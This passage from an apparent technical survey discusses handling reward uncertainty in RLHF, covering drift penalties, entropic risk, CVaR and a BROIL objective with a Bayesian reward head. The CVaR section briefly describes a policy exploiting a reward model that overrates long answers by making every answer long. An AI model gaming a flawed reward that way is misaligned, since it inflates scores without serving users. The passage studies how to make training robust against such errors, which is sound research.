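where π₀ is the starting model. If every answer has the same reward, this is simply the starting model. A large κ also keeps the policy close to it. Because the starting model learned from example answers, the penalty pulls the policy towards imitation, much as a low λ does with baseline regret.

The penalty can be read as a max-min method. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws on a theorem that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward when an opponent can change the reward within certain limits. Those limits depend on κ and the starting model, not on how well the comparisons support each score.

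The main difference from baseline regret is that the drift penalty applies whether or not the reward models agree. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave 1% of the time incurs a penalty of κ × ln 100, or about 4.6κ. Under baseline regret, it would incur no penalty if the change increased reward under every hypothesis. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends a compromise, with a larger drift penalty where the reward model is uncertain and a smaller one where it is confident.

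Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the drift penalty to the choice of ensemble rule. They replace the score of each answer with its entropic risk, the smooth measure that Javed and colleagues tried in PG-BROIL, and set η = 1/κ. The entropic risk approaches the mean score when the drift penalty is heavy and the lowest score when the penalty is light. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ. They note that tying η to κ is a simplification, and they report no experiments. They mention CVaR only as an option for scores with heavy tails.

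Some of the benefit of worst-case scoring may come from weakening the reward signal. Yan and colleagues tested this with rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution. A constant reward damaged the language model least, a single random reward damaged it most, and the lowest of five random rewards fell in between. The lowest of five draws has a standard deviation of about 0.67, so using it resembles raising κ by half. But Coste and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker signal doesn't explain all of the benefit, because their cautious rules with a small drift penalty did better than a large penalty alone.

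### CVaR over answers, criteria and users

Recent work often applies CVaR to language models, but usually to aleatoric risk. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) consider the worst-scoring answers under one reward model, and *RiskPO* (2025) uses related tail measures with rewards from automatic checks. These methods can make bad answers rarer, but they don't protect against errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates long answers, a policy can raise its worst scores by making every answer long.

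*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) combines CVaR over outcomes with a set of plausible rewards. Its method plans optimistically over that set, whereas BROIL is pessimistic.

Other methods handle several objectives that all matter. *RVPO* (2026) scores answers on up to 17 criteria and penalizes uneven performance across them. In five training runs at each model size, it achieved higher average scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than a method that averages the criteria. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) considers users who weight several rewards differently. More evidence could rule out a mistaken reward hypothesis, but it would not make a second medical criterion or another user's preferences irrelevant.

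Training can also use uncertainty about the reward to encourage diverse answers rather than caution. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its answers across those that different plausible rewards favour. With an ensemble of language-model judges, this method handled noisy rewards better than pessimistic ensemble methods.

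### BROIL's objective with a Bayesian reward model

The Bayesian linear head would make it fairly easy to apply BROIL to a language model. Such a reward model scores an answer as w · z, where z is a list of features from a frozen network and the weights w have a Gaussian posterior with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. Let d be the average features of the new policy's answers minus those of the starting model's answers to the same prompts. With the starting model as the demonstrator, the baseline regret is w · d, and at α = 0.95 BROIL's objective becomes

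m · d − 2.06 × (1 − λ) × √(dᵀΣd)

The starting model has d = 0, so it scores zero, as copying the demonstrator does. The square root is the standard deviation of the gain over the posterior, so the objective penalizes changes to the model only in directions where the reward is uncertain. At λ = 0.5, for example, a change with an expected gain of 1 scores 0.9 if the standard deviation of its gain is 0.1, but −1.06 if the standard deviation is 2.

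Computing an approximate posterior is already practical. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) computes one over a head with about 512 parameters, but uses it to choose which answers people should compare next. An experiment could use such a posterior to train policies at several values of λ, then ask people to judge policies that are equally far from the starting model. The frozen features would remain a weak point, because every hypothesis shares them and they may not distinguish correct answers from confident but wrong ones.
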